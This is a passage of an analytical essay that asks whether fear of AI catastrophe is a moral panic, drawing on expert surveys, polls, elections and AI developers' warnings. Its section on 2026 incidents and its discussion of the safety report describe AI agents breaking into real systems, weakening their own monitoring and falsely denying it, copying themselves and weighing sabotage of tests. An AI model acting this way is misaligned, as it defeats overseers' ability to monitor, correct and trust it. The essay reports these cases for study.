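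The last sign gives a mixed result. Public attention to AI surged after the release of ChatGPT, yet in Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two surveys. On this measure, attention rose without a rise in the estimated danger. But between the same two surveys, the date by which the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They thought the danger was closer, though no larger, which is a reason to pay it more attention.

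Maneri, who studied moral panics about urban security in Italy, doubts that opinion polls and crime data are independent of the panic. He argues that they reflect changing practices, priorities and definitions. Expert estimates of AI risk could have the same weakness, since experts see the same news coverage as everyone else.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Several other groups have estimated the danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert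 AI Panel* (2025). The table also includes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the estimates Hilliard and colleagues cited.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
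| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters and a smaller group of AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Panel members with expertise in this risk | AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
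| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 21.5% looks far more alarming than the other figures, mainly because Saeri and colleagues define catastrophe more broadly. Their definition includes more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that their own figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study supports serious concern about AI in the next few years, but it does not show that experts see a one-in-five chance of mass death.

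Risk estimates also differ greatly depending on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the institute's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in its rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A reader who accepted the median estimates for 2100 in both scenarios, and thought the two equally likely with nothing in between, would put the risk at about 6%.

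Forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected all but six of 39 tasks to be feasible for AI within ten years. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Being wrong about mathematics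 doesn't make the researchers wrong about extinction, but it is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight.

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. As a rough comparison, the median expert on the panel gives a 1% chance by 2030, and 5% by 2050, that AI kills a tenth of humanity, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger's estimate is therefore well above the typical expert's, but it is not outlandish. About half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, though without his ten-year limit.

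The public considers smaller AI disasters less likely than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Yet in the spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. If a moral panic had made the public exaggerate AI's dangers, the public should have overestimated the risk of a disaster too.

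Many AI researchers think that much public worry about AI is misinformed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Many of them evidently believe both that the public is worried for the wrong reasons and that the problem deserves more work.

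### Who counts as disinterested

Kaufmann checked the case for the Iraq War against the work of intelligence analysts, but AI has no equivalent of those analysts. The people who know the newest models best work for companies that sell them. Academic AI researchers' careers depend on the technology's promise, and safety researchers' careers depend on its dangers. Superforecasters have less at stake but know less about AI.

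How organisers recruit a panel can strongly affect its answers. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the selected experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event started, an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey. The paper attributes the gap partly to audience members having chosen to attend.

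Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint about Grace and colleagues' survey, that asking about extinction promotes the idea. The survey allows a partial check, because one question did not single out extinction but asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% from the question that asked directly about extinction. The wording therefore seems to have affected the highest answers more than the typical one. Grace and colleagues also compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar.

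Forecasters' past accuracy has not so far shown which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome, and found that the group's median forecasts of scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The group's worry about AI did not stop it from forecasting test scores well, but test scores are much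 easier to predict than a catastrophe.

Discussion does not necessarily narrow disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people who were recruited because they disagreed about that risk. The concerned group predicted a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group predicted 0.12%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest thing to a disinterested analysis. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is not neutral, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the probability of doom as 20%. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were among the reviewers. But Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan,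 one of the senior advisers, have together attacked extinction forecasts as "pseudo-quantification". Since nobody in this debate is wholly neutral, a text that people with opposing views have checked is a reasonable substitute for a neutral one.

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They write that experts disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. By this standard, James Lewis's flat dismissal of the threat also goes beyond the evidence.

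### Kaufmann's tests on two texts

The *International AI Safety Report* is also a warning, so Kaufmann's four tests can be applied both to it and to a much more alarming one, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. The surveys have to be the standard for comparison, because the safety report cannot be used to judge itself.

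| Kaufmann's test | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Claims go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible | No | Yes, in their certainty |
| Worst case on largely unrelated questions | No | Mostly |
| Double standard for evidence | No | Partly |
| Circular reasoning | No, but one argument comes close | No, but one argument comes close |

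The book meets the first test because it is so certain. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better than people, their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. A superintelligence would be more powerful than such machines, so the researchers might have given it a higher figure, but hardly one near 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%, those of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both prominent for their warnings, as at or below 20%, and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. Many experts think extinction is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares present it as the predictable result. The Bush administration overstated its certainty about Iraq's chemical weapons in a similar way.

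Bengio and colleagues are much more cautious. They write that current systems do not pose immediate loss-of-control risks, and that there is too little evidence to tell whether present capabilities will grow into dangerous ones.

On the second test, Yudkowsky and Soares give the alarming answer to nearly every question that matters to their conclusion. They argue in their book that training will not give an AI the goals its makers want, that the goals it does acquire will leave no room for people, that the AI will be able to defeat humanity, and that its makers will not get a second chance. Some of these answers are linked, since an AI able to defeat humanity would probably also be good at hiding its intentions. But whether training can produce decent goals is a separate question from whether an army or a power grid could withstand an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares do decline to predict when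 superintelligence will arrive.

The safety report includes many reassuring findings. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which they might copy themselves. Progress might slow or stop by 2030, according to the report. It leaves out some subjects, such as bias and privacy, because it concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems, but limiting the topics is different from selecting the most alarming findings on each one.

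The third test is harder to apply to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares treat strange behaviour by current models as evidence that developers cannot control what they train, but treat good behaviour as only weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Some of this apparent double standard is reasonable, since a bridge that collapses under a car is unsafe, but one that holds a car may still collapse under a lorry. However, the same reasoning would let them discount any number of good results, so they should explain what would change their minds.

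Bengio and colleagues describe the limits of the alarming experiments. In one, a model switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it, but researchers had told the model to pursue its goal "at all costs". In another, a model appeared to copy itself to a new server, but researchers had given it the opportunity, and the files were only presented to it as its own.

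Both texts risk circular reasoning. In the safety report, the risk arises because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and might behave well only for that reason. If investigators treated bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment, no result could reassure them. The report avoids this because it has separate evidence that models recognise tests. It reproduces written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model considered whether to "purposely sabotage" its own performance. The book comes close to circular reasoning when it argues that a superintelligence would find some way past any defence. If the only reason is that a superintelligence is by definition able to do so, the argument assumes its conclusion. But the book argues for its claim about goals separately, based on how developers train AI.

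A warning needs to meet only one test to count as threat inflation, so the book qualifies and the safety report does not. The label fits the book less well than it fits the case for the Iraq War, because Yudkowsky and Soares hold no secret intelligence, run no agency and have published their whole argument. The result shows that they are far more certain than the evidence available to other experts allows, but it does not prove them wrong about superintelligence.

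### Sentience, speculation and general intelligence

Some arguments in the academic literature on existential risk are weaker than those in either of these texts. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers they reviewed linked loss of control to inner states such as consciousness or sentience. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of "its own mortality". Bareis and colleagues are right that such claims go far beyond any evidence.

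The safety report does not depend on claims of this kind. For example, it defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it explicitly assumes nothing about whether AI is conscious. Bareis and colleagues also want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into society. Bengio and colleagues partly do this when they examine which important systems an AI can reach and what its operators permit it to do.

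A more radical criticism is that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can, is an illusion. Bareis and colleagues cite scholars who reject the mechanical view of intelligence behind the idea because it ignores the many ways people understand intelligence. Grace and colleagues' survey gives this criticism some unintended support. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that even specialists lack a stable idea of what they are forecasting.

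Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive therefore deserve less trust than their exact dates suggest. But an AI agent doesn't need general intelligence, however it is defined, to break into a computer system.

### The incidents of 2026

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google have also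 confirmed that their models entered companies' systems during tests.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying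 explanation.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI that is capable of undermining human control, inclined to do so, and deployed somewhere that gives it the chance. The incidents provide clear evidence of the chance, since ordinary mistakes gave agents access to real systems. They also show some of the capability, because the agents got in. The evidence on inclination is more ambiguous. Anthropic's models were carrying out an assigned task, and testers had told them it was a simulation, so their fault looks more like recklessness than hostility. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring are more worrying, because human control depends on monitoring, and a false denial makes a fault harder to find.

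In February the safety report described misaligned behaviour as rudimentary and seen mainly in laboratories. Within months, agents were entering systems outside laboratories. On this point the report, the most careful of the warnings, understated how soon the problem would appear, and sceptics can no longer call misaligned behaviour purely hypothetical.

The number of cases is much less informative, because nobody can turn 19 incidents into a rate without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents performed in the same period. Maneri's point about crime data also applies here, because a rise in reported incidents may reflect more agents, better detection or greater willingness to publish. Companies also choose which cases to disclose, so the published ones could be the worst or the least embarrassing.

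The incidents do not show whether a catastrophe will happen, because small failures like these would come first whether or not developers later prevented a large one. None of the published accounts describes an AI that kept control of a system against sustained efforts to remove it, or that pursued a hidden goal of its own over a long period. Bengio and colleagues think a severe loss of control would require an AI to combine several advanced abilities over an extended time while people tried to stop it.

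Even the smaller disaster the forecasting panel considered, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is far worse than anything in these cases. The median expert and superforecaster gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They answered in May and June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its four intrusions and before Australia learned of the Medicare breach.

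## Whether AI risk concern meets the criteria of a moral panic

A moral panic requires more than exaggerated warnings. The table applies Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria and Garland's two additions to the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Its last column covers the reaction against the people who give these warnings, whom sceptics call "doomers".

| Criterion | Fear of AI catastrophe | Reaction against "doomers" |
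|---|---|---|
| Concern | Met | Partly met |
| Hostility | Partly met | Met |
| Consensus | Partly met | Not met |
| Disproportionality | Partly met | Partly met |
| Volatility | Not met | Not met |
| Moral condemnation (Garland) | Partly met | Met |
| Symptom of wider decline (Garland) | Not met | Partly met |

### A common worry that few people put first

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September 2026 that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a somewhat lower figure the same month. In March, 41% had told YouGov they were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race. Coxon's warning, the summer's incidents and the milder wording of Quinnipiac's question may each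 explain part of the difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac results.

YouGov found that 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned. This is weak evidence against the idea that people fear AI because they know too little about it, though many technology workers have never built an AI model.

Americans fear human misuse of AI more than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

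Few Americans rank AI among the country's main problems. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July 2026 to name the most important one, fewer than 0.5% mentioned the advance of computers or technology. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, lists every topic that at least 4% of registered voters most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI is not among them. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation.

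These surveys came before the September warnings, but the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were still voters' top priorities in late October, as Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

AI nevertheless had a visible part in the November elections, mainly through data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. But these votes are poor evidence of fear of catastrophe, because someone can oppose a data centre next door over noise or electricity bills without having thought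 about loss of control.

The results for candidates are also hard to interpret. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) lost. Public First, which favours AI safety rules, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Yet Democrats won almost everywhere, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Gage also reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups lost, but a campaign group can improve its record by opposing candidates who are already likely to lose. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

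Fear of AI catastrophe is common enough to meet the criterion of concern, but it is shallow for most people, who worry more about prices. In a discussion published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to the public and worried that it would take a crisis.

### Who the folk devil would be

AI fits the role of folk devil poorly, though it is the most obvious candidate. Cohen's folk devils had no good qualities, whereas many Americans choose to use ChatGPT. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet many were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

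Some writers avoid this problem by defining a moral panic without an enemy. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* requires disproportionate claims and volatile amplification, but not hostility or consensus. But volatility is the one criterion of the original five that AI risk concern does not meet.

Company leaders fit better. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. The dislike crosses party lines. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a backlash from both parties made the industry's super PACs change tactics before the election.

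Nonprofits including Public Citizen also went to court on 12 November 2026, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Street protest is harder to measure, but in October Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried a photograph of "a small group" holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

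Six days after the lawsuit, the Center for AI Safety, a campaigning research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

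The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People who disagree about the danger can therefore share a low opinion of Anthropic. This hostility is partly a complaint about hypocrisy, which even someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can make.

AI companies are also more powerful than a typical folk devil. Garland lists marginalised outsiders among the conditions that make a moral panic more likely, but these companies have money, lawyers and influence. Some of their leaders also issue warnings that critics quote against them. Distrust of the companies is strong and sometimes bitter, but it resembles public anger at oil or tobacco companies more than the reaction to the Mods and Rockers.

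### Agreement about rules, dispute about the danger

Large majorities of Americans agree that AI needs safeguards. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, while 9% opposed such standards. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

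The criterion, however, concerns the threat and who is to blame for it. People can support safety standards without holding a view on either, just as they can support seat belts without expecting a crash.

Americans are increasingly divided by politics over the threat itself. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Similarly, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

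The split may be recent. In October 2025 data on Americans' worries about AI, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. The study covered 16 kinds of worry, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so there could have been a gap on extinction alone that didn't show up in the total.

Between 2023 and 2026, only liberals became much more worried about AI, although conservatives had access to the same facts. Sceptics could use this split as evidence that the fear follows political cues. But political loyalty could equally have kept conservatives calm, since President Trump opposes a slowdown. The polls do not show which group judged the facts better.

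Neither party has yet made the issue its own. Daniller and colleagues found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 issues in the survey. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit.

Experts do not speak "with one voice" either, since their estimates of the danger differ widely. Governments disagree as well. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, while the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Public opinion also differs between countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in the West.

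Hall and colleagues' version of moral panic theory therefore does not fit. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's looser version, which requires agreement only within a segment of society, fits American liberals moderately well. The criterion is therefore partly met, although treating 61% of one political camp as a consensus would make most contested subjects count as panics.

Some prominent warnings are disproportionate because they express far more certainty than the evidence supports, but the most careful ones are not. Media attention has been volatile, rising and falling in waves, but public concern has stayed roughly level since 2023.

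### Immoral conduct or a technical hazard

Some critics condemn AI companies in openly moral terms. Coxon accused them of gambling with people's lives, and the headline in Common Dreams referred to the industry's "corruption". Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told reporters she couldn't understand why China's development of AI should stop the United States from being "more humane" about it.

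Yet the remedies people choose suit a technical hazard better than a sin. People who think something is wicked usually want it abolished, as with the white slave trade, rather than tested for safety first. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted development slowed, not stopped.

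If moral or religious feeling drove worry about AI, we would expect spiritual people to worry much more than others. Clearer Thinking found that spirituality and being a woman were the only two characteristics that noticeably helped predict concern, but both effects were very modest. All the characteristics in the model together explained just 8% of the variation in concern.

The moral criticism is also aimed mostly at companies that take risks with other people's lives, not at the technology as indecent in itself. People would criticize a manufacturer that sold cars with faulty brakes in the same way. So the fear of AI catastrophe has a moral side, but it depends on the danger, and most of the criticism would disappear if AI proved safe. The elders who disapproved of the Mods, by contrast, would have gone on disapproving of them even if there had been no fights.

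Garland's other addition, the belief that the conduct is a symptom, appears mostly in criticism of AI that has little to do with losing control of it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that investment in AI is about "hoarding power for the few" and urges campaigners to connect AI with wider movements against tech oligarchy, which treats AI as a sign of what is wrong with society. This worry is nearly the reverse of loss of control, because an oligarch would benefit most from an AI that obeyed perfectly. Gage accordingly lists AI safety, AI ethics and AI populism as separate political factions.

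A defender of the moral panic label could cite Cohen's later remark, quoted by Garland, that successful panics find "points of resonance with wider anxieties". For AI, one plausible anxiety is distrust of the powerful. In July, 28% of Gallup's respondents named the government or poor leadership as the country's main problem, compared with 5% who named moral, religious or family decline. Garland also suggests that societies choose folk devils onto whom they can project guilt and mixed feelings, and many people use chatbots made by companies they distrust. The evidence so far shows that such feelings exist alongside the alarm about AI, but not that they caused it.

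### Closer to a risk scare

Ungar's account of risk anxieties explains more of the concern about AI than moral panic does, especially the unresolved disagreement among experts. Some of the evidence is easier to verify than Ungar supposed, since observers can check what AI agents did to a company's computers.

Blame also shifts, as Ungar described. Coxon blames the companies, the companies point to their competitors and ask governments to act, and Trump warns that a slowdown would help China. The public has several targets too. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But blame now falls on well-known companies and executives, rather than on the faceless corporate routines in Ungar's account.

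Ungar's account fits the source of the alarm less well. The votes against data centres match his description of a risk scare, in which ordinary citizens put the powerful on the defensive. But some of the warnings about loss of control come from the executives and researchers who build the systems, so powerful people are raising the alarm about their own work. That fits neither a risk scare nor a moral panic as he describes them.

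In her study of fears about the internet, Cavanagh found that British newspapers often portrayed the paedophile in the chatroom as ill rather than evil, a menace whom institutions had failed to contain. She called this a division into "demons and failures". Fear of AI follows a similar division. Nobody can sensibly call a machine wicked, so people fear it and blame the companies for failing to control it. The machine is a weaker "demon", however, because unlike the paedophile it has not broken a moral rule. On blame and expert dispute, fear of AI catastrophe is a risk scare with some of the hostility of a moral panic.

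### Treating the "doomers" as folk devils

People who call AI fear a panic also name an enemy. Trump ("HOAX"), Sacks ("Doomer Industrial Complex") and Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley ("Panic-as-a-Business") all portray a group whose scaremongering endangers the country's prosperity or its lead over China. If moral panic theory is neutral, it should apply to this reaction too.

Hostility is easier to find in the reaction against AI fears than in the fears themselves, because "doomer" refers to a recognisable type of person and is usually derogatory. The moral language is also stronger, as in Andreessen's comparison of delay to murder. Thierer and Thielman treated a single bill in Congress as a symptom of a wider problem, the start of a new age of radicalism, and their predictions about its effects contained some exaggeration.

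The reaction against AI doomers falls well short of the consensus criterion for a moral panic. Officials, investors and policy analysts share it, but most of the public wants the safety standards that doomers ask for. The reaction is not volatile either, since Weiss-Blatt has published yearly reviews of the AI panic since 2023. The elite-engineered account of moral panic fits it best, except that the sceptics may well believe what they say.

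The doomers are also better funded than most folk devils. By Gage's count, super PACs concerned with AI safety or AI populism spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, and those on the technology industry's side spent $27.9 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the industry's main network $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave the same amount. This struggle is closer to Garland's idea of a culture war between groups of comparable strength than to a moral panic on either side.

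## Why AI developers warn about their own technology

Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the AI industry's campaign network. On 30 November 2026, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also published a memo proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, observe that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, but these companies are begging for them.

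Each of the three framings predicts that a different group will raise the alarm. In Cohen's model of moral panic, respectable outsiders such as editors and bishops accuse a weak group. In the panic cycle, threatened industries and professional critics raise the alarm about someone else's invention. If AI fears are threat inflation, the alarm should come from elites who benefit from it.

### Warnings from inside the field

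In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did academics including Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, also signed. He had left Google earlier that month so he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

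In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

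Amodei did ask for that in September, in a three-step plan: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and speed limits among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that within nine hours Elon Musk had written that "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis had backed the general direction. In November Amodei proposed turning much of this into law.

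AI developers who warn about their own technology are powerful and may gain from the warnings, so their position best fits threat inflation. They are not outsiders accusing a weak group, and they do not speak for a threatened industry. But threat inflation also requires exaggeration, and an elite with something to gain can still describe a danger accurately. Sceptics have offered three accounts of how the developers gain.

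### Capture, marketing and distraction

David Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks uses it for rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. He wrote that the November plan would impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family". A company with one model family can spread the price of an audit over millions of customers, whereas a small firm that adapts many models for particular clients might have to pay for an audit of each one.

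In October, Sacks objected on similar grounds to a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier systems, and Sacks expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wants product liability, rather than prior approval, to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told an interviewer that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Like Thierer, he sees both calculating elites and a frightened public in the same episode.

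The capture argument can hold even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that its proposals all benefit it. Amodei lent this view some support when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

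The second explanation is that developers use fear as marketing. Craig Jones, chief security officer of Ontinue, argues this in DRJ's *Decoding Anthropic’s Era of Fear Marketing*. Anthropic introduces new models with long safety documents, often before it publishes prices or performance scores. A corporate buyer who reads that Anthropic checked whether a model could help attack critical infrastructure concludes that the model must be powerful enough to be useful. Jones says Anthropic selects and frames real risks in ways that suit its business, though he does not accuse it of lying. He says its tests mostly show a model helping people with the relevant knowledge work a bit faster. Quartz similarly read a January 2026 essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement".

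Jones's low estimate of the risk is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. The announcement did advertise the model's power, but few companies would choose a marketing campaign that led the government to take control over when they could sell the product.

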